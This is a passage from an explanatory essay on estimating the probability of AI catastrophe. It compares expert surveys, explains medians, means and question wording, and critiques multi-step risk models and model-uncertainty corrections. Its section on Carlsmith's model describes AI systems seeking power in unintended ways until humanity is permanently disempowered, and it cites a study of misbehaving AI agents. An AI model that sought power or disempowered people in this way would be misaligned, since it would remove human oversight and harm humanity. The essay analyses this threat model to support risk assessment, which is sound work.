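The researchers' answers are also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In a newer survey, described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a policy preference, which someone could hold whether they put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

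In the XPT, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out before the end (51%, compared with 19%). The difference between the two groups' medians may therefore partly reflect who joined and who stayed, as well as expertise in AI or skill at forecasting.

Views on AI risk also vary with professional background. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Only about a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field also found that the least concerned participants knew the least about ideas in AI safety.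 It is unclear from the survey whether learning about the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to learn about them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event began. Researchers who were asked nearly the same question by AI Impacts gave an average of 16.2%. The audience had chosen to come, but they also answered more than two years later, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and saw slightly different wording. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

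| Study | Design | Who answered | Event and deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | One-off survey with randomly assigned wordings | 1,321 of the 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment due to AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| XPT, June–October 2022 | Tournament with debate in teams | Domain experts; superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100, any cause | Medians 20%; 9% |
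| XPT | Same | Domain experts; superforecasters | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Medians 6%; 1% |
| XPT | Same | 29 AI experts; 88 superforecasters | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | Medians 3%; 0.38% |
| Sceptics and concerned group, April–May 2023 | Eight weeks of joint research and debate | 11 sceptics; 11 concerned | Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 | Medians 0.10%; 25% at the start, 0.12%; 20% at the end |
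| Sceptics and concerned group | Same | Same | Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | Medians 30%; 40% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Survey of attendees | 59 people | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | Repeated panel survey | Experts | Death of over 10% of humanity in five years due to AI, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
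| LEAP Wave 9 | Same | Experts; superforecasters; public | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Medians 62%; 70%; 35% |

### Medians, means and shares

The AI researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from the same answers. If five people said 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16%. If the last person had said 12% instead, the mean would be 6% and the median would still be 5%. The median is the middle person's estimate, while the mean also depends on how alarmed the most alarmed people are.

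A third way to summarise the answers is to count the respondents whose estimates are at or above some threshold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. Readers can easily mistake "half of researchers say at least 10%" for "researchers say 50%", and neither should be compared with a median.

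Group medians also can't always be combined the way one person's probabilities can. To find how much of the total risk experts attribute to AI, the LEAP researchers divided each respondent's figure for AI by that person's figure for all causes, then took the median of the results. It was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Dividing the group's median for AI by its median for all causes also gives 67% for rapid progress, but the two methods can give different results because the two medians can come from different people.

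### How the question is put

In a separate test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

The test changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more. AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own survey. A researcher who believed in a risk of 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, though one would expect them to have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates. These are reasonable arguments against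 a 750,000-fold error, but they are weaker against a tenfold error, which would be enough to turn 5% into 0.5%.

Wording affects experts' forecasts too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. They gave even odds that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

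AI Impacts also asked about extinction or similar disempowerment in three versions, each put to a random group. The median was 5% for AI advances in general, 10% for human inability to control AI, and 5% for AI advances within the next hundred years. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher than the probability for AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, though, so no single researcher gave contradictory answers. Many people also choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The difference between 5% and 10% therefore means little in surveys like these.

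Earlier estimates can also pull answers towards them. The XPT's organisers gave participants background material on AI risk that listed seven previous figures, four of which were exactly 5%. Our expert can check her own answers for such effects by answering in both formats on different days. If she says 5% on Monday and "1 in 1,000" on Thursday, she doesn't yet have an estimate to compare with anyone else's.

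### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

One survey respondent may answer 1% and another 9%. A single respondent may also be unsure whether to answer 1% or 9%, and write down 5%. If researchers collect only one number from each person, they can see how much respondents disagree but not how unsure each one is.

When LEAP's researchers ask about quantities, they measure both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high forecast. For example, the median expert's middle forecast for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%, with a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 9%. Across all questions of this type in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within forecasters accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between them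 for 51%.

The split is even if, for example, one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours, another expects 26%, and each has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Each expert's own variance is 8² = 64. Their best guesses both lie 8 points from the average of 18%, which adds another 64. Half of the pooled variance of 128 therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from the disagreement between them. Looking only at their best guesses, or only at one expert's range, would miss half of the variance.

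The surveys in the table mostly report one probability of catastrophe per person. A single probability for a yes-or-no event already averages over that person's doubts, so the spread in the surveys' risk figures is disagreement between people. We therefore can't assume the same split for estimates of catastrophe.

One person's forecast can span a much wider range than the best guesses of a group. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence. At the summit a month later, half of the 59 respondents put their best guess for human-level AI between 2031 and 2036. The milestones are different, but the ranges differ mainly because Kokotajlo's covers everything he thinks fairly possible, while the summit's shows only where respondents' best guesses fall.

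Among the XPT's superforecasters, the highest probability given for extinction due to AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Some of this disagreement may have little to do with AI. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological risks, which suggests that people differ in how dangerous they find the world in general.

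The confidence intervals could easily lead a reader to miss all this. For the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from all causes, the top of the 95% interval was only about twice the bottom. According to a reply beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the interval describes uncertainty about what the median person in the group would forecast, not each forecaster's own uncertainty. With four times as many superforecasters, the interval would be about half as wide, even if none of them knew anything more about AI.

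### Forecasts of other people's answers

Our expert needed a probability of rapid progress to combine LEAP's 10% for rapid progress with its 2% for slow progress, and the 30% used above was made up. The panel's first report seemed to contain a better figure. In the version of 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario by 2030, and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

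The experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the general level of AI progress. So the 23% was a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will say, but the report presented it as a forecast of AI progress.

Yarrow Bouchard found the error, and Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, kept a dated record of the argument. Bouchard's first complaint was about the scenarios. Even the slow one has household robots that can load a dishwasher, and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. A respondent who expected less than that had no other option to choose, and might also take the scenario as a hint about what to expect. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching"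 covered slower progress too, and agreed to add those words to the results. (Some panelists, the author mentioned, thought that the slow scenario had already come true.)

On 20 November Bouchard raised the more serious objection, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of victory might be 70% or 90%, but not 55%. Bouchard had also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might well answer 100%, since the volcanologists will all know whether it happened, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

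The author had defended reporting the answers as probabilities, arguing that predictions of a panel's verdict draw on the wisdom of the crowd. Bouchard failed to persuade the institute to change this, but a blogger called titotal took up the argument and succeeded. By 2 December the institute had revised the report and the post announcing it. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Titotal published a full explanation four days later.

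The difference can be large. Suppose our expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. The average share is then

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

This has the same form as the equation with *a* and *b*, with the panel's vote in place of the claim. Her best answer is 35% if the institute scores her by the square of her error, and 20%, the share in the likelier case, if it scores her by the absolute size of her error. Neither scoring rule makes 23% her best answer. Someone who shares her view of the panel but expects an average share of 23% must think rapid progress is only about 5% likely.

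It is also uncertain whether the experts answered the question as written. The descriptions of the scenarios fill several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. The new wording describes the question correctly, but readers can't tell from it what the respondents believed.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Anyone can count the votes, so the researchers can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. The institute also pointed out that this was one question among many and that the report's main findings did not depend on it.

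A later question keeps that advantage, and panelists answered it with a probability. In the eighth wave, from April to May 2026, they gave the chance that before 2100 more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 80%. This is still a metaprediction, as the panel could be wrong or slow to agree, but the event being forecast is clear. The ninth wave's catastrophe questions were about deaths rather than votes, so the 2% and 10% are ordinary conditional probabilities. The 23% can't be used as the weight to combine them.

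## Putting uncertainty on the steps of a risk model

Our expert has so far treated her 5% as a single judgment. She could instead list the steps that lead to a catastrophe, give each one a probability, and multiply them. She can then say which steps she is unsure of, since she may be confident about one and have little idea about the next. But replacing each step's probability with a distribution affects the mean and the median of the result differently, and it is easy to base a bet on the wrong one.

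### Six steps multiplied

The best-known model of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. (Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic in November 2025.) It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. In the model, a catastrophe by 2070 requires six things to be true. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

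1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
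6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%,

which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% but didn't publish new figures for the steps. Raising the first step to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%, so a belief that powerful AI will come sooner can't explain the whole change.

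*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the steps don't have to be independent for their probabilities to be multiplied, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth step, for example, applies to a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and would be far too high for a world picked at random.

People may still find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so give the later ones probabilities that are too low. They may also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the product. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak because he already knew the first answer. When a group of superforecasters assessed the six steps in 2023, their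 medians for the individual steps multiplied to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole chain was 1%.

Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the steps, which gave results from about 1% to about 40%. This range shows how far the estimate could move, but not how likely it is to be near either end.

### One answer drawn at random for each step

The fullest attempt to put a distribution on the result is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes under the name Froolow. Froolow entered it in a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is built, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction.

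Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. He based the questions on Carlsmith's model but assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, because the contest was about AI that is out of control. The average answers to the six questions were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

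Froolow then simulated the spread of opinion. For each of the six steps, a spreadsheet drew one respondent's answer at random, so a single run could combine answers from six people. It multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were under 3%, about 5% were 50% or more, and the mean was 9.7%.

The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each product *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies all 5,000 odds together, takes the 5,000th root, and converts the result back into a probability.

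Froolow explains the low figures by pointing out that a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%. Even if the sixth and last answer is 100%, the highest possible, the product stays at 1.3%. This correctly explains why so many products are small, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is less likely than people thought.

### Why the mean stays where it was

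Let *X* be the probability of one step and *Y* the probability of the next, given the first. Our expert is unsure of both. She gives a weight P(*x*) to each possible value *x* of the first and a weight P(*y*) to each possible value *y* of the second. If learning *X* would tell her nothing about *Y*, the weight of any pair of values is P(*x*) × P(*y*). The mean of the product is then

Σ Σ *x* *y* P(*x*) P(*y*) = [Σ *x* P(*x*)] × [Σ *y* P(*y*)],

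which is the mean of *X* times the mean of *Y*. A third step can be added in the same way, by treating *XY* as a single quantity. Only the means of the steps appear on the right, so if she widens the range for a step without moving its mean, the mean of the product can't change.

Suppose she gives two steps a probability of 50% each, for a product of 25%. She then admits that each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%. With four such steps, the mean is 6.25% and the median 0.8%. About two thirds of that mean comes from one of the 16 combinations, in which all four steps are at 90%.

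For a single bet she should still use the mean. She can learn from the median that most combinations of values give a lower risk than the mean, while some give a much higher one.

Froolow's survey follows the rule. Multiplying the ordinary means of the answers to the six questions gives 9.7% without a simulation. The 18.7% is higher because Froolow averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of the odds. With that method, raising one answer from 99% to 99.9% changes the average about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, so people who were nearly certain of a step raised the average for that step.

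The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore combines two changes of method. Replacing the geometric averages of the steps with ordinary ones lowers the figure from 18.7% to 9.7%. Replacing the ordinary average of the products with a geometric one lowers it from 9.7% to 1.6%. These averages differ so much because the answers are widely spread, but that spread doesn't justify using the lowest average as the estimate.

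### Where the spread does change the answer

Froolow took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), where the spread does matter. The paradox is that we see no other civilizations, even though the galaxy has so many stars that we might expect some. In a toy example, the probability that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to 0.1, the probability is one in a billion. We should then expect 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is only 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

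The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both versions, but the chance of finding none differs because the same nine factors apply to every star. If one factor is tiny, there are probably no civilizations anywhere. Pearl's double-headed and double-tailed coins similarly make two tosses in a row give the same result.

But the probability for any single star is one in a billion with or without the spread. An AI catastrophe that can happen only once is like the single star. The spread would matter for questions about many cases that share the same unknown factors, such as the chance that none of 1,000 similar AI systems ever causes a serious accident.

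### When the steps rise and fall together

The proof assumed that learning about one step tells our expert nothing about the others. In general,

mean of *XY* = (mean of *X*) × (mean of *Y*) + covariance of *X* and *Y*,

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together and low together. Suppose one unknown fact about AI decides whether her two steps are both at 90% or both at 10%. The product is then 81% or 1%, and its mean is 41% instead of 25%. (If one step were high exactly when the other was low, the product would always be 9%.)

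This kind of dependence links our doubts about the probabilities of different steps. For instance, if AI systems turn out to be very hard to understand, we should raise both the chance that they are hard to align and the chance that people fail to correct them later. It is easy to confuse this with dependence between the events themselves, which conditional probabilities already handle.

Now suppose that the two pairs of values come from two people, a pessimist who says 90% for both steps and an optimist who says 10% for both. Someone who thinks each of them equally likely to be right should say 41%, the average of 81% and 1%. If she instead draws an answer at random separately for each step, she also includes two combinations that neither person gave, 90% then 10% and 10% then 90%, and these lower the mean to 25%.

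The same thing happened in Froolow's survey. When a commenter raised the problem, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers together and averaged the products. The mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.7% from random drawing, and slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. The geometric mean of the odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. (Some respondents skipped questions, which may account for a little of the difference.)

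Estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report show a similar pattern. Carlsmith and nine reviewers gave a definite figure for each of the original six steps. Multiplying each person's six figures together gives ten products, which average 10.6%. Drawing the figure for each step separately at random from the ten answers to that step would give a mean product of only 5.6%.

Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method, but replied that few of the correlations between answers were large, and that most of the large ones involved the question about alignment. Merging steps that might be redundant also left the geometric mean about the same. Froolow also thought an error of about half was not fatal when people were unsure of the order of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the claim that many products are small, but a poor one of the mean, because six steps make 15 pairs, and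 modest correlations between many pairs can together change the mean by a factor of two.

It is less clear that all of the correlation should be kept. Some of it may come from temperament, since a gloomy person may choose high numbers for every step whatever the evidence. Drawing the numbers at random removes this effect, but also any real connection between the steps. Our expert can avoid this tradeoff by naming the facts that would affect several steps at once, estimating the whole chain under each one, and averaging the results.

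| Figure from Froolow's survey | How to calculate it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 18.7% | Average each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | A chain of typical answers, with no spread |
| 17.3% | Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the ordinary mean | The probability for a single bet if each respondent is equally likely to be right |
| 9.7% | Draw each step at random, multiply, then take the ordinary mean | The probability for a single bet if doubts about the steps are unrelated |
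| Just under 3% | Take the median of the randomly drawn products | The level that half of the random combinations fall below |
| 1.6% | Take the geometric mean of the odds of the same products | The typical size of a random combination, with great weight on very low ones |

### The wrong number for a bet

The survey's results show that 1.6% is too low to use as the probability for a bet, because if 5% of the possibilities carry a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

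One critic illustrated the problem with a game. A player tosses two coins and wins if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Her chance of winning is therefore 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, she should play, because she gains $5 on average. If she used the geometric mean of the odds instead, she would estimate her chance at about 9% and refuse.

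Froolow replied that the preference for the geometric mean was a weak one, that the ordinary mean also had a reasonable defence, and that any single figure hides what matters. The average person has slightly fewer than two legs, but a shop that stocked trousers to fit the average would sell none. That is a good reason to look at the distribution before choosing a plan. But someone who has to accept or refuse a bet still needs one number, and the trousers don't make 1.6% the right one. (Forecasters also use the geometric mean of odds to combine different people's opinions, which is a separate problem.)

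The 1.6% is also sensitive to how extreme answers are treated. Froolow had to change every answer of 0% to 1%, because a single zero among the products would have made the geometric mean zero. When Froolow left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the figure rose to about 7%.

### Routes that the chain leaves out

A chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six steps. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. This addition doesn't cover catastrophes in which AI helps people do terrible things on purpose.

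Froolow chose to leave deliberate misuse out of the survey, so calling its low-risk results "safe" is misleading. The average answer gave a 62.5% chance that nobody would order the AI to do something catastrophic, which leaves a 37.5% chance that somebody would. Multiplying that 37.5% by the average answers for the two earlier steps gives a 27% chance that someone gives such an order. The model counts all of that 27% as avoiding out-of-control AI. A random draw with a very low chance that nobody gives the order therefore produces a tiny risk, even though misuse is almost certain in that world. Froolow acknowledged that AI might kill most people in such a world anyway.

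We can include other routes by adding them up, provided that no outcome counts twice. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that AI transforms the economy, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. The other two, p₃ and p₄, are the probabilities that a takeover leads to doom by each of two routes, with p₄ applying only if the first route doesn't happen. If all four were 50%, the first route would have a probability of 12.5% and the second would add 6.25 percentage points.

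How much this matters depends on what the first chain covered. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* describes a scenario model in which the risk from losing control of AI is about 6%, assuming that AI with general human-level abilities arrives by 2070. Counting other catastrophes related to such AI raises the figure to about 12%.

Some critics thought the chain was the wrong way round, because humanity needs several things to go right to survive. Suppose survival required four steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%. The earlier arithmetic would then apply to survival, so the mean risk would be about 94% and the median risk 99%. Spreading out the probabilities of the steps would now raise the median risk. The method therefore moves the median towards whichever outcome happens if any step fails, so it doesn't favour low risk in general.

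Froolow agreed that doubt about the model's structure needed separate treatment, and said that a search had found only one published model with a probability for every step. Froolow suggested that critics who preferred another structure should publish it with numbers. The challenge was fair, though a lack of rival models in 2022 was not evidence that Carlsmith's model had the right structure.

### Finding the step that matters most

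Froolow concluded from the simulations that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. The survey can't establish this, because each respondent gave only one number per step and didn't say how unsure they were. The distribution shows how the respondents' opinions can combine, so we can't read it as the probabilities of the worlds we might be in.

A distribution can still help our expert decide what to investigate. Froolow compares the problem to a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder tells the owner that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year, while other houses have a 1% chance. The owner's probability for a single bet may still be 10%, but she would now want to know who wired her house. If the bad electrician did, she should replace the wiring, and if not, she can stop paying for expensive insurance.

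If the steps in a chain are unrelated and research changes the probability of one, the total changes by the same factor. Moving Carlsmith's 95% for the sixth step to 90% or 100% changes the total only from 5.1% to 4.9% or 5.4%. The third step, about how hard alignment is, matters much more. Carlsmith gives it 40%, and if our expert thinks research could move that to 10% or 70%, the total could become 1.3% or 9.0%. She should therefore look for the step whose probability could change by the largest factor. If that step is linked to others, she will also learn something about them by resolving it, and the total may move even further.

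*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* looks for such steps by comparing the simulations with a risk under 3% to those with a risk over 35%. The two questions that best separated these groups were whether somebody would deliberately order a catastrophe and whether an AI that had gained some power could go on to disempower humanity. Froolow recommended studying the second, because the first concerns misuse. The self-described experts also differed most from the full group on the second question, averaging 75.9% compared with the full group's 57.0%. Using the experts' average for only that step in the full group's chain raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, more than half of the way to the experts' 29.6%.

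A step can matter a great deal and still be hard to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI risk, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. Answering one of the best questions it found would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups.

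## Allowing for the model being wrong

A chain of steps gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming the chain describes the world well enough. Our expert could spend weeks on the spread for each step and still have a model that leaves out something important. To allow for this, she also needs to estimate the chance that the model is wrong and the chance of a catastrophe if it is.

### When the doubt is larger than the risk

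Imagine a scientific report that puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the probability of the disaster only if its argument is sound. A reader wants to know

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound).

The equation with *a* and *b* applies here too, and the statement one level up is now that the argument is sound. Suppose the reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that even if it does, the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, and the first adds only one in a billion. Her estimate is about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the scientists redid their work and got one in a trillion, her estimate would barely change.

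A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main case is the particle collider. Some people feared that collisions might create a black hole, or a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the second risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the argument as a whole would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it calculated. And it did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not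 destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to observe the opposite. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed. (Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year.)

Physicists sometimes quote far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The physics may imply odds that low, but they can't be anyone's credence, because the chance of a mistake in the physics is much larger.

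A second, independent argument would help here in a way that greater precision won't. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Mangano's study took this approach, arguing that any black holes would decay almost at once and that, if they didn't, natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

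Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The estimate becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or one in ten million. So the first level of doubt multiplied the risk by 1,000, and a very pessimistic second level took back a factor of ten.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

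In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. He calls this the confidence inside the argument. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less sure, because programmers write bugs and staff publish figures with the candidates' names swapped, and such errors happen more often than once in a billion times. Her confidence outside the argument is the lower figure she reaches after allowing for them.

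Alexander argues that a flaw in the model should move her back toward 50%, even if a bug could just as well have made the figure too low. She would have said 50% before seeing the model, and only good information can move her far from there. If she trusts the model 99%, her confidence in the incumbent is about 99.5%. The challenger's chance is then about 0.5%, a hundredth of what it was at the start, and a more confident model would not reduce it further.

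A lottery ticket is different because, with a billion tickets, each has a one-in-a-billion chance before anyone builds a model, so doubting the model doesn't lead us back to a higher estimate. The lottery may be rigged, but we have no reason to think it is rigged in favour of this ticket. Ord and colleagues give a similar answer to people who worry that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil. If nobody can describe how dropping it would end the world, then *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

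There is no agreed starting point for the probability of an AI catastrophe. An election between two candidates starts at 50% and a lottery ticket at one in a billion, but if our expert's argument about AI fails, she might base her starting point on how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes, on what other informed people say, or on what happens when one group becomes far more capable than another. Two people can agree completely about her chain of steps, and about how far to trust it, and still reach different credences because they would go back to different figures.

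### High and middling estimates

The formula pulls high estimates down. Suppose someone has an argument that makes catastrophe 95% likely, trusts it 70%, and would say 10% without it. Then

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 10% = 69.5%.

To keep a credence of 90% or more, he would have to be at least 94% sure that the argument is sound, and few arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet justify that much confidence.

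Ord and colleagues think the correction matters little for estimates in the middle, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. This is right for an argument with only 1 chance in 1,000 of being flawed, since even a flaw that made disaster certain would raise a 10% risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But arguments about AI are much less reliable. Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's soundness by whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For her chain, our expert might put these at 80%, 60% and 99%, which gives a 48% chance that the argument is sound. Nearly all of her doubt is about the theory and the model, because anybody can check the multiplication of six numbers.

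*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The second term is therefore seldom much larger than the first, unlike in the collider case. The two are more often similar in size, and the second can raise or lower the estimate.

### Stacked corrections

Few people show how they correct a model's output. Liam Robins, a mathematics student who writes about AI policy, has done so twice, with very different results. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he explains what he now thinks was wrong with the first attempt.

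In June 2025 he took a list of 11 claims from Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI doom. Most of them, if true, would be a reason not to expect doom: for example, that human-level AI isn't coming soon, or that intelligent machines will turn out to be moral. Robins gave nearly all of them a probability and calculated a risk of 30.63%. This seemed too high, so he multiplied it by three corrections:

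- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had failed;
- 0.2, because superforecasters gave very low figures;
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials did not seem worried.

Together these multiply to 0.09, which gave 2.76%. Less than two weeks later he updated the post because a paper from Anthropic on misbehaving AI agents had persuaded him to lower the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. This raised the modelled risk to 37.5%, which the same corrections reduced to 3.38%. People quote both 2.76% and 3.38%, but the two figures come from the same method.

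Robins called the corrections Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira reminded him that such factors multiply odds rather than probabilities. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054, so even if all three factors were right, the answer should have been 5.1%. The mistake matters more for higher figures. Robins's multiplication can never give more than 9%, even if the modelled probability of doom is 100%. Applying the factors to the odds instead turns a modelled 99% into about 90%.

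Shapira also questioned the first factor. Whether humanity dies out in 2027 or survives for ages, people living before 2027 would see that it had never gone extinct, so that observation can't favour either outcome. Robins accepted that he had not been reasoning in a properly Bayesian way, and has since dropped the factor. I think this answers only part of the original point. Many failed prophecies were about famine or tyranny, which people would have survived to see come true, so those failures are still some evidence about how far to trust prophets.

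By the end of the conversation, Robins had softened the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and his estimate had risen from 3% to 8% without any change to the model.

### Corrections that share evidence

Even when someone applies Bayes factors to the odds, she can multiply them together only if each one adds something new. For two pieces of evidence, the second factor has to be

P(second if doom, given the first) / P(second if no doom, given the first).

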